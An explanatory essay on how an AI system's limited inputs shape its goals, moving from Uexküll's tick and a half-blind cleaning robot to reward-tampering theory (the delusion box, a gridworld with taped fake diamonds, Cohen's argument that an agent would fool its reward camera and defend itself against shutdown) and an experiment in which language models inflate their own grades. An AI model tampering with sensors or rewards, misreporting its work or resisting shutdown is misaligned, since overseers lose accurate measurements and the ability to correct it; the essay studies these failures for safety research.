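# How limits on what an AI system perceives shape its goals

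## What reaches an AI system, and what a goal can be about

An AI system acts on inputs that record only part of the world. A chatbot receives text, and a robot receives camera images and readings from its joints. During training, a program also computes a reward, which is a number based on whatever measurements the program has, and the training process changes the system to raise that number. The reward, like the other inputs, leaves things out. These omissions matter for AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) because they affect which goals a system can represent, which goals training gives it, and whether it pursues a state of the world or only the signs of that state.

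### The tick and its observer

Biologists had words for this before computer scientists did. In *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, Jakob von Uexküll (1934) called the world an animal perceives and acts in its Umwelt, German for "environment", and asked readers to picture it as a soap bubble around the animal. He gave the example of a female tick, which has no eyes and uses the light sensitivity of her skin to climb to the tip of a twig. She waits there until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of mammals give off, and then drops. If she lands on something warm, she finds a hairless spot, burrows in and drinks. Landing on something cold means she has missed and must climb again.

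In one experiment he describes, researchers offered ticks other fluids behind an artificial membrane, and the ticks drank anything of the right temperature. Nothing that reaches a tick distinguishes blood from any other warm fluid. To an onlooker in the woods, her goal seems to be blood only because the warm fluid under a mammal's skin is blood.

A person observing an animal also has a limited set of senses, and can be wrong about which senses the animal has. In a newer translation of the same book, von Uexküll's *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), the animal's Umwelt is a piece cut out of its surroundings, and those surroundings are "nothing else but our own, human environment". Uexküll himself left out some of the tick's senses. Ticks also detect carbon dioxide, and *Ticks home in on body heat* (Carr and Salgado, 2019) showed that two species can locate a person from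 several metres away by radiant heat, which earlier experimenters had concluded ticks did not use.

Roboticists took up the idea, though Uexküll would probably have objected. He rejected the view that living things are machines, and by Umwelt he meant a world that a subject experiences. *Mind After Uexküll* (Feiten, 2020) distinguishes this sense from a deflated one, in which an Umwelt is just the part of the physical world that a creature's body lets it perceive and act on. In 1997, for instance, the philosopher Andy Clark compared the tick with a robot called Herbert, and he later wrote that a simple robot could have an Umwelt without experiencing anything. In *What Is It Like to Be a Robot?*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks prefers Uexküll's narrower term Merkwelt, the world a creature can sense, because it can be discussed without raising questions of consciousness. Brooks says engineers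 can in theory know a robot's Merkwelt completely, since they chose the sensors and can trace where each reading goes. He adds that some AI techniques make it uncertain how the robot interprets those readings.

The alignment essay *The AI is the model* uses the tick to make a point about human values. A person who wants to go to the gym wants something that exists in a person's Umwelt. If an AI models the world as atoms, that want has nothing to refer to in the AI's model until the AI builds abstractions for "gym" and for the person who wants to go there, so stating a goal requires concepts. The deflated sense of Umwelt is enough for this and the other questions about AI goals.

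### A cleaning robot with half a view

The standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Partially observable" means that the agent cannot tell for certain from its inputs what state the world is in. A simple example that shows the parts of a POMDP is a room-cleaning robot whose camera covers half the room.

- The states are the ways the world can be, whether or not anyone perceives them. The room has a left and a right half, each clean or dirty, which makes four states.
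- The actions are what the agent can do. This robot can sweep the left half, sweep the right half, or push whatever dirt lies on the left over to the right.
- The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Sweeping a dirty half cleans it four times in five. Pushing always works. No new dirt arrives.
- The observations are the inputs that reach the agent. Here each one is an image of the left half, with or without visible dirt.
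- The observation rule gives the probability of each observation in each state. Dirt on the left shows up in the image four times in five, a clean left half never looks dirty, and the right half has no influence on the image at all.
- The reward is a score for each step. The designers would like to give one point whenever the whole room is clean (the intended reward). All they can compute from the camera is one point whenever the image is free of dirt (the implemented reward).

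The condition of the right half is a latent variable, a fact that the robot does not observe and can at best infer. To act sensibly it needs a belief state, a summary of what its past observations and actions imply about the present. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians, gives the update in two steps. The agent first carries its old belief $q_{t-1}$ forward through the transition rule $T$, given its last action $a_{t-1}$, and then corrects the result by how well each state $z$ explains the new observation $x_t$:

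$$\bar q_t(z) = \sum_{z'} T(z \mid z', a_{t-1})\, q_{t-1}(z'), \qquad q_t(z) \propto p(x_t \mid z)\, \bar q_t(z).$$

Suppose that each half starts with an even chance of being dirty, and that the first image is clear. Either the left half is clean or the camera missed the dirt there, so the chance that the left is dirty falls from one half to one sixth. The chance for the right stays at one half. Now the robot sweeps the right half. The camera will never show the result, but the transition rule alone lowers the chance of dirt there to 10 percent. A second clear image lowers the chance for the left to about 4 percent. No number of clear images would change the 10 percent for the right, but one more sweep would cut it to 2 percent.

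The robot does all of this arithmetic with its own copy of the rules, which may be wrong. Levine gives the example of a pizza delivery drone. If its map labels a highway as the delivery address, the drone will set the pizza down in traffic, even though nothing is wrong with its goal.

### The room and the image

The robot's goal could be that there is no dirt in the room, or that there is no dirt in the image. A robot with the room goal has to sweep both halves, but one with the image goal has no reason to sweep the right half. When there is dirt on the left, a robot with the image goal should push rather than sweep. Pushing guarantees a clear image, while sweeping leaves a 16 percent chance that the next image shows dirt, because the sweep fails one time in five and the camera detects the remaining dirt four times in five. Pushing is useless for a robot with the room goal, because the dirt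 is still in the room.

Covering the lens would also serve the image goal. That is observation tampering, which means changing a sensor's output instead of the thing it measures. Pushing the dirt is different because the camera still works as designed and the dirt has moved.

Both kinds of goal have respectable theories behind them. In the economist's picture, as Levine sets it out, an agent maximises a utility function over whole trajectories, including hidden states. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, the goal is a probability distribution over observations, and the agent acts to get the observations it prefers. For example, a creature that strongly expects a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The theory also has a separate term that values information about the hidden state. Any preference over observations can be written as a utility function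 over trajectories, because trajectories contain the observations. But a utility function over trajectories can't always be written as a preference over observations, because two trajectories can look the same to the agent and differ in something that matters, as a clean right half and a dirty one do here. Even a common definition of an agent doesn't separate the two kinds of goal. The survey *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (2025) repeats Franklin and Graesser's definition, in which an agent acts partly to affect what it senses in the future, and this would fit the push as well as the sweep.

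An agent can have a goal about something it never perceives. The robot, for example, can use its belief state to choose whichever action makes a clean room most probable. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at enough goals must have learned how its world works. They defined goals as desired states of the world, possibly several in sequence. An outsider can recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The 2025 proof assumed an agent that observes everything. Cifuentes (2026) removed that assumption in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, and also noted that an agent whose actions depend on observations can achieve a goal about states "without realizing it".

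One of Cifuentes's examples has three states and two actions. To reach the third state, the agent must take one action in the first state and the other in the second, but those two states produce the same observation. An agent that always responds to the same observation with the same action never reaches the third state. An agent that picks its actions at random is certain to reach it eventually, but until then it can't tell from its current observation how far along it is. Cifuentes's theorem holds even in a world where every state looks identical. In that world, the agent knows nothing about which state it is in, but it does know the transition rule, which it needs to judge which of two goals is more likely to succeed.

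He calls this a "weirdness" and suggests that phrasing goals in terms of observations could avoid it. But in a world where all states look the same, an agent with observation goals can be optimal while knowing nothing about the world. The theorem also puts no penalty on slowness, and Cifuentes says that adding one might make the result false. It further assumes that somebody can give the agent a goal written in terms of true states. Designers of real systems mostly cannot do this, so they have to convey what they want through instructions and through rewards computed from observations.

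### The agent, the reward calculation and the evaluator

At least three parts of the training process may receive different information: the agent, the calculation that produces its reward, and the evaluator. The evaluator is the person or program that judges the agent's behaviour, which supplies the feedback behind the reward. Sometimes the reward calculation closely follows the evaluator's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare samples of a model's behaviour and a reward calculation is trained to predict their choices, so the reward also omits whatever the people could not see.

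In the cleaning example, it matters a great deal whether the robot or the reward program sees only half the room. If the robot gets a second camera on the right half while the reward program stays connected to the first, the robot perceives the whole room, but pushing dirt to the right still earns full marks. The second camera may even make things worse, since the robot can now see exactly where the reward program's view ends. Alternatively, the robot could keep its half view while the reward program reads dirt sensors under the entire floor. Training can then teach the robot to do what its designers want about dirt it cannot observe, for example by sweeping the right half on a schedule.

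The owner who looks in each evening is the evaluator. If the open door hides the heap on the right, the owner approves, and nobody finds out that the reward program needs fixing.

### What a language model reads

A present-day agent built on a language model perceives mostly text. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) lists the agent's sources of information. One is the context, which is the text and other input the model has when it produces its next output. The context includes recent conversation, records of the tools the agent has called, and its own earlier reasoning. The agent may also be able to search documents and databases, and some agents take images. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format and receives the tool's output as text. *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* adds program code and the HTML source of web pages.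 Each of these sources is a channel, a route by which observations arrive, and each has its own gaps. For example, a web page's source may not show how the page looks to a visitor.

The list also includes the knowledge stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The model uses this knowledge to interpret everything else it receives, somewhat as the drone uses its map, but can't learn from it what is happening now.

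In the *TerraLingua* (2026) simulation, language-model agents share a grid world that they perceive only through text. At every time step, each agent receives two prompts. One states the physical rules of the world and the available actions. The other gives the current observation: the things within view, messages from other agents, and the agent's own memory, which is text it wrote at the previous step. In POMDP terms, the agent receives its observations and part of its transition rule through the same channel, as text. If a sentence in the prompts were false, the agent could detect the error only by comparing it with other sentences or with what the model learned in training.

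Leaving a fact out of a model's input can constrain the model more firmly than telling it to keep the fact secret. In *Situating AI Agents in their World*, Bentley, Lim and Ishikawa (2025) applied the Umwelt idea to security design. They wrote a document about a fictional pandemic, had a model produce a separate version for each of five audiences, and gave each of the other agents only its own audience's version. They then tried to trick the public's agent into revealing the mortality rate, for instance by claiming that the figure was no longer secret. The agent never revealed it, but in a conventional set-up, where the agents share one group chat, the figure leaked up to 83 percent of the time. The test was small (one document, three kinds of trick, 30 repetitions), but the explanation does not depend on its size, since a model can hardly disclose a figure it never received.

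### Where the reward goes

Reward is absent from the list of channels, and this is easy to get wrong. In ordinary reinforcement learning a language model does not read its reward. The model receives some input $h$ and produces an output $a$. A separate program scores the output with a number $r$. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights $\theta$, in the simplest version by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h),$$

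where $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability the model gave to that output and $\alpha$ sets the step size. A high score makes the same output more likely after similar inputs, and a negative one makes it less likely. The score multiplies the change from outside; it is not part of $h$. (A developer can paste scores into the context, or a model may come across the scoring program among its files. In those cases the reward, or its source, becomes one more observation.)

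The update in this procedure strengthens whatever produced the scored output. It does not follow that the trained model wants reward. Levine warns against assuming so, citing Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* and experiments by Langosco and colleagues, and says that a theory able to predict a system's effective goals from its training would be an important advance. Suppose that in every training room the right half is already clean, that the robot knows this, and that it never tries the push. The room goal and the image goal then both require only sweeping the left half, so they earn the same points and the reward favours neither. A system that then competently pursues the unintended goal in new situations shows goal misgeneralization. If the robot does happen to try the push, the implemented reward favours it, and training shifts the robot towards the image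 goal.

### Four questions to ask of a case

"It couldn't see" can describe very different failures in which an AI system pursued the wrong thing and somebody had an incomplete view of the world. These failures have different remedies, and four questions help tell them apart.

1. Who lacked the information? If the robot could see the heap on the right and the reward program could not, a better camera for the robot will not help.
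2. Could the agent alter the channel? A robot that can reach its own lens has options that a robot under a ceiling camera lacks. The same goes for a language model that can edit the log its evaluator will read.
3. Could the agent have inferred the missing fact? The cleaning robot can work out that a swept right half is probably clean. Had nobody told it that the room had a right half, it would have had nothing to reason from. An agent with sufficient evidence that still reaches the wrong conclusion has misread its inputs, which is a different fault from not receiving them.
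4. What changed the behaviour? Candidates include a new sensor, a sentence added to the prompt, a different reward and further training. If the robot stops pushing dirt as soon as someone tells it about the right half, ignorance looks like the cause, and if it carries on, the goal itself comes under suspicion. The inference is not watertight with language models, because a sentence that supplies a fact can also act as a hint about what the user wants.

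## An agent that can alter its own sensor readings

A cleaning robot whose goal is a camera image with no mess in it has an obvious reason to cover its lens. Theorists worked out which other goals would give an idealised agent a similar reason to alter its sensor readings, well before anyone had built a machine that could act on such a reason.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent and runs whatever program the agent gives it. Each action therefore has two parts: an ordinary action, which affects the world, and a program $d_t$ for the box. The world produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

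$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the program passes observations through unchanged. The box stands for any way an agent could tamper with its own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its reward.

The agents in the paper are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, but it shows what an agent with unlimited intelligence would do. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in what they count as utility and how they weight the future. None of them knows about the box at the start, but each has explored enough to think one probably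 exists.

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 every time. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth more than $p$ per step, and ignoring it is worth less than $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

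$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the threshold for $p$ is about 67 percent. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 91 percent. Raising the reward for honest work only delays the switch because, as Hibbard (2012) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions*, exploration can bring $p$ as close to 1 as the agent likes.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, only once, when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It can have the box play the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If real success takes ten steps and the box's sequence takes three, the agent uses the box whenever $p$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1 percent.

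The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next input. The real world is complicated and leads it to make mistakes, so it uses the box to give itself monotonous input instead. It deludes itself in this way even though it has no reward signal to seize.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. Its utility rises as it rules out possible environments, and the output of a program it wrote itself gives it no information about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly, perhaps trying the box but not using it consistently.

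An agent whose utility depends on what it observes does not always delude itself. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility depends only on its history of observations and actions, yet the agent can't satisfy it with observations of its own making. That doesn't help a designer who wants a floor swept, and Hibbard looked for another solution because knowledge-seeking is such a specialised goal.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Hibbard also describes the arguments for the first three agents as "not complete proofs though they are written formally". The argument about the reward-seeking agent needs little more than the arithmetic above, so a full proof would probably not change much. The claims about how learning agents behave in the long run are less secure.

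An agent that has taken over its inputs can still be harmful. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. In a simplified case, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The box already gives it the maximum reward, which it can lose only by ceasing to exist. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, and could make one by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

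### Pictures taped to the lens

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same incentive with a game small enough to score by hand. An agent walks around a grid that contains one diamond, one rock and a goal area, and pushes objects by walking into them. Its designers want the diamond in the goal area. The agent sees only four tiles, up and to the right of it, and the reward program receives the same view. At each step, the program gives the agent a point for every diamond in the most recent image of the goal area.

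Two special tiles alter that image. When the agent steps on the first, a fake diamond appears over one of the four visible tiles, like a picture taped to part of the lens, and stays in view wherever the agent goes. The second does the same with fake rocks. If the agent tries to add a fifth picture of either kind, all of them disappear.

An honest agent steps up, steps right to push the diamond into the goal area, and stops. It then earns one point a step, the most it can earn without tampering, since the grid has only one diamond. A tampering agent visits the first special tile four times, walks to where it can see the goal area, and earns up to four points a step while the real diamond stays where it was.

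Tampering takes longer to set up, say twelve moves against two for the honest route. After 14 moves the honest agent still leads by 13 points to 12, but after 15 it trails by 14 to 16. After 100 moves it has 99 points and the tampering agent has 356. If the designers could give the reward they intended, one point for each step with the real diamond in place, the honest agent would have 99 points and the tampering agent would have none.

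Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with its reward program's input if it changes how that input relates to the features of the world that matter for the task, and the change goes beyond the range its designers intended. The definition includes the intended range because an agent that only turns its head also changes what its camera shows. It refers to features that matter for the task because a camera with a photograph in front of it still records what is in front of it, but no longer shows where the diamonds are.

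To find the source of the incentive, they draw a causal influence diagram, a graph in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first may affect the second. Write $S$ for the state, including where the objects are, $\Theta^O$ for the observation rule (here, which pictures cover the lens), $O$ for the observation and $R$ for the reward. The agent's first action can reach the next reward by two routes:

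$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

The designers intended the first route. Both routes pass through the observation, which is the reward program's only input, so the program gives the same reward for a taped diamond as for a real one. A diagram can rule out an incentive if it has no route, but a route doesn't prove that the incentive exists, since an arrow means only that an effect is possible. The evidence that tampering earns more reward in this game is the score of 356 to 99.

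The diagram also has an arrow from each observation to the agent's next action. An agent that spoils its view will act on worse information, so it has some reason to keep the view clear. The reason is weak in this grid, because an agent that knows the layout can find the goal area with its lens covered and has nothing to do once it arrives. If the goal area moved, the pictures would hinder the agent more.

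This restraint disappears if the reward program has its own camera, because the agent can tamper with that camera and still see where it is going. The same is true of a human evaluator's camera, if the agent can block it. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent is almost as unrestrained, since it can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of each observation alone, while their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves.

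### Paying for the whole history

A reward program that receives only the latest image can't distinguish a taped diamond from a real one. In the gridworld, the full record of observations and actions is enough to tell them apart, because it shows every visit to the special tile. Everitt and colleagues show that using the full record works in general, provided some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably completes the task. The program gives reward as long as the record matches that rule. In the gridworld it would reward up, right and stop, and a tampering agent would lose all reward with its first step towards the special tile.

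They admit that this is not much use as it stands, since anyone who could write down the right actions could program them into the agent. A practical history-based reward has to recognise a finished task however the agent got there, so it also has to recognise any sequence of actions that would corrupt the view. The list of such sequences is short in a grid with two special tiles, but nobody knows how to write it for a robot with arms in a kitchen. An agent that could replace the reward program would also defeat this kind of reward, because the old program can't withhold points once a new one is running.

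### Paying for what the agent believes

Hibbard's solution was to compute utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and judges from this belief that they are reasonably happy. Since he wants them to stay happy, he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would mislead him about how they are.

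His formal example has three hidden variables, each either true or false. The agent has two displays that normally show two of them, and it scores a point when its guess matches the third. It can also make the displays show anything. The variables follow a fixed rule, except that at each step there is a 1 percent chance that one of them is reversed. The third variable always repeats the value that one of the displayed variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can guess right every time.

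An agent that fakes its displays has to extrapolate from the last thing it saw, and its guesses become less reliable as reversals accumulate. Hibbard's rules imply that the guesses would be right about 72 percent of the time after some 70 steps and would drift towards 50 percent after that. Faking the displays also gains the agent nothing, because its score depends on the modelled value of the third variable, not on the displays. Hibbard concludes that the agent will not fake them.

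Without the 1 percent, the agent could learn the rule, stop looking and still guess right forever. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world his agent would place no value on further observations. It would then have no motive to fake or protect them.

Hibbard demonstrates the idea in two small examples but does not prove it for any broad class of agents. His approach also requires the designer to specify what the agent should care about before the agent has learned a model that might contain it. In a small example, "the variable that is not displayed" is enough. For a goal such as keeping John Smith healthy, the learned model would need to contain something that closely matches John Smith. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard says the approach needs an accurate model, but he thinks an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters first, such as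 a person being shot while drying their hair because they mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

Everitt and colleagues turn Hibbard's idea into a belief-based reward, which takes the agent's belief state as input. This reward can work in their gridworld because the agent starts with a clear view and can get it back by trying to add a fifth picture. Keeping track of the real diamond as well as the pictures therefore helps a model predict future observations.

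A belief state is a list of numbers, and their meaning can change. Suppose a model represents 90 percent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1). After more training, it might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If state 1 means that the diamond is in the goal area, a reward function that favors a high first number will now reward the agent for keeping the diamond out, even though nothing in the grid has changed.

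An agent that foresees this reversal has a reason to stop its own model from changing, since its later self would otherwise undo its work. Preventing the change keeps the goal stable, but the agent may also resist training that would make its model more accurate. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative agent that plans as if it will always use its present model, so it has no reason to interfere with training. But this agent isn't protected from the reversal, and someone still has to update the reward function whenever the encoding changes, which requires being able to read the agent's beliefs. If the reward function interprets some belief states incorrectly, the agent can earn reward by getting into those states.

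### Treating reward as evidence

History-based and belief-based rewards require the designer to write down what counts as success, whereas with ordinary reward a person can just score the results. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to keep that convenience while preventing wireheading, in which an agent gains reward by taking over the process that measures or delivers it.

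In this model, the agent does not know the true utility function $u^*$. A person, or a program acting for one, looks at the state $s$ and gives it the score $u^*(s)$. The agent's sensor may distort this score, and the agent receives only the resulting reading $r$. Its task is to use $r$ as evidence about $u^*$ and to make $u^*$ high. An agent like this ought to care about the world and treat its sensor as a source of information.

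An agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal can still have a reason to alter its sensor. Take a chess-playing agent that can either hold a neutral position or lose on purpose. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth +1. The neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses and also jams its sensor at +1, its own rules of inference make it certain that losing is worth +1. Since +1 is better than 0, it chooses to lose and jam the sensor, creating evidence for a goal that is easier to achieve. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser would.

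Their restriction compares two forecasts. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will receive the reading $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability of $r$ that follows from its beliefs about the true utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two agree for every possible reading, in every state the action might lead to. With the sensor jammed, $B$ gives the reading +1 a probability of 1, but $C$ gives it only one third, so the agent may not jam the sensor. For the actions that remain, the value works out as

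$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s),$$

in which the reading does not appear. Losing is now worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(+1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing it should. Jamming the sensor would be like holding up a picture of milk while opening the door.

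The method was tested on a toy problem with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward. The ordinary agent always went to a state where the sensor gave the highest reading, whatever the true score. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only among states with an accurate sensor.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences for later work. The two forecasts must also agree whenever the sensor is accurate. In the toy problem, they ensured this by starting from two states where they knew the sensor was accurate, but such states may be harder to find in a large system. Some distortions also pass the test. In the neutral chess position, for example, both theories predict a reading of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 would go unnoticed, although the agent would gain nothing from it.

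One candidate for the true utility function is "whatever the sensor reads". Every possible reading fits this candidate, so no reading can be evidence against it. Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent that considers it plausible may still have a reason to tamper with its sensor. They hope that giving such candidates a low enough starting probability will keep that reason too weak to matter.

### The number on the box

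In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would take that candidate seriously and run an experiment to check it. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

He asks listeners to imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. This generous assumption removes the problem of measuring what people want. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent then has at least two explanations for its past rewards. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, while the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. Both fit the past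 rewards perfectly as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

To find out which is right, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper. Cohen and Hutter explain in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, their short version of the argument in The Conversation, that the agent can then no longer believe its past rewards always matched the box, and it starts maximising the number its camera sees.

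In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay whose title gives his estimate of the danger, Cohen counts six assumptions behind the conclusion that such an agent would kill everyone. In plain terms they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth the price.
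3. It does not start out with a strong bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would secure its reward for the long term.
6. If people try to stop it and it is possible for the agent to win, it probably will.

The third assumption does not always hold, as Cohen says. For an agent that plays only chess, the hypothesis "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than one about the planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chessboard. The agent would also struggle to test the more complex hypothesis by making chess moves. But for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers, the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

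One of the interviewers suggests putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could still hold the proximal hypothesis with a small addition, that reward is what the camera sees except when someone presses the button that cancels it. Enough exceptions might make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent stops considering it, and Cohen would like someone to find out whether that could work. The second assumption can fail too, and Cohen says he has designed an agent for which it does.

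The last two assumptions explain how fooling a camera leads to catastrophe. When the other interviewer asks why the agent wouldn't just hack its own memory, Cohen answers that it would still expect somebody to shut it down the next day. An agent that wants the highest number for a million years will go to great lengths to raise its chance of success from 99.9999 to 99.99999 percent, which could include defending itself against comets. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, whose reward was already at the maximum, had the same reason to protect its survival.

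The experiment with the paper works only if the agent is trying to maximise its reward, whatever that turns out to be. An agent that already cared about the number on the box would conclude only that its camera was now wrong, just as someone who tapes a picture of a full tank over a fuel gauge still cares about having fuel.

### Would training produce an agent that wants reward?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* questions whether training produces agents like that. Training only strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded behaviour, and Turner points out that these need not include any thought of reward. An agent that earned its points by moving diamonds may end up wanting to move diamonds. If it then found out about the special tile, it would have no use for a picture of a diamond. It might even avoid the tile, because a reward for taping pictures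 would train it to tape more of them and neglect the diamonds.

What an agent happens to discover in training also matters, as with the cleaning robot's push. In the gridworld, the honest route takes two moves and the tampering route gives no reward until several moves later, so an agent that learns by trial and error could learn to take the honest route and never find the other one.

Turner's objection does not affect the mathematics of the delusion box and the gridworld, since the agents in both maximise reward by definition. Everitt and colleagues say they ask only what would happen if an agent did optimise its reward, not whether training would give it some other aim. The objection concerns how many real systems the results describe. It is weakest against a system that predicts the reward each plan would bring and picks the plan with the highest total. Everitt and colleagues' standard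 agent works this way, but a language model that never reads its reward is not designed to.

Cohen's first assumption is in effect a reply for the remaining cases. He imagines an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points in each game, check the guess, and use the remaining tries to collect them. Cohen accepts that an agent could master a narrow task without such reasoning. But he thinks any agent that succeeds at difficult and valuable real-world work would have to reason about what it is supposed to accomplish, even if its makers found it by random mutation and selection.

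This shows that a capable agent needs to be able to work out what earns reward, but not that it must want reward above everything else, just as an employee can understand the bonus scheme without caring only about the bonus. Turner's argument gives a reason to doubt that a trained agent will want reward, but it leaves open what the agent will want instead. An agent that learned to want diamonds in the image, for example, would still tape up the pictures. To find out what training does produce, researchers have since given language models the chance to change their own grades.

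## Language models that set their own grades

Some training methods have a language model judge its own work. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises its own outputs, and the criticism helps produce training data. If a model's judgment of its work also sets its reward, the model can get more reward by grading itself higher, without doing better work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests whether this happens by training two small models.

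### When full marks are always available

Africa and Ting start with a POMDP in which the reward depends only on observations and lies between 0 and 1. They make three assumptions:

1. One action, the tampering action, always earns the full reward of 1.
2. Honest actions, which affect observations only by changing the state of the world, earn at most $r$ on average, and $r$ is less than 1.
3. The tampering action is available in every state.

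Their lemma says that an agent maximising the implemented reward should then tamper at every step. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount $\gamma$. For the tampering action $a_w$ and any honest action $a$,

$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; 1 - r.$$

If $r = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always tampers gets a total reward of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. No plan can do better, because no step gives a reward above 1. An agent that works honestly on the first step gets at most 0.8 for that step and $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for the rest, a total of 9.8, which is $1 - r = 0.2$ below the maximum. An agent that never tampers gets at most $0.8 \times 10 = 8$.

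The conclusion can fail if any of its assumptions is false. If an inspector catches tampering 30 percent of the time and scores it 0, tampering earns only 0.7 on average, less than honest work that earns 0.8. If honest work can also earn 1, the agent loses nothing by being honest. If tampering works only once, an agent that tampers and then works honestly can get $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$, slightly more than the 8 for honesty throughout. But if the designers respond to the tampering by shutting the agent down, it gets only 1.

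Africa and Ting then ran an experiment to see whether training leads real models to tamper.

### Two models and three conditions

In the experiment, an action consists of a response $y$ and a grade $g$ between 0 and 1. If the grade is the reward, the model can tamper with it simply by writing down a 1. The designers have already given the model control of the reward channel, so it doesn't have to discover a special tile or gain access to a camera.

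Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have roughly 8 and 7 billion weights. The tasks were labelling film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

- In Control, the model only answers, and an external score of the answer is the reward.
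- In Honest, the model answers and then grades itself, but the external score is still the reward.
- In Selfgrade, the model answers and grades itself, and its grade is the reward.

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of letting the grade set the reward.

On summarization, Llama's reward in Selfgrade quickly rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Inflation on summarization was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest, so the models overrated their summaries even when they gained nothing from doing so. On sentiment, inflation in Selfgrade was only about 0.20. On arithmetic, Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 but inflated its grades.

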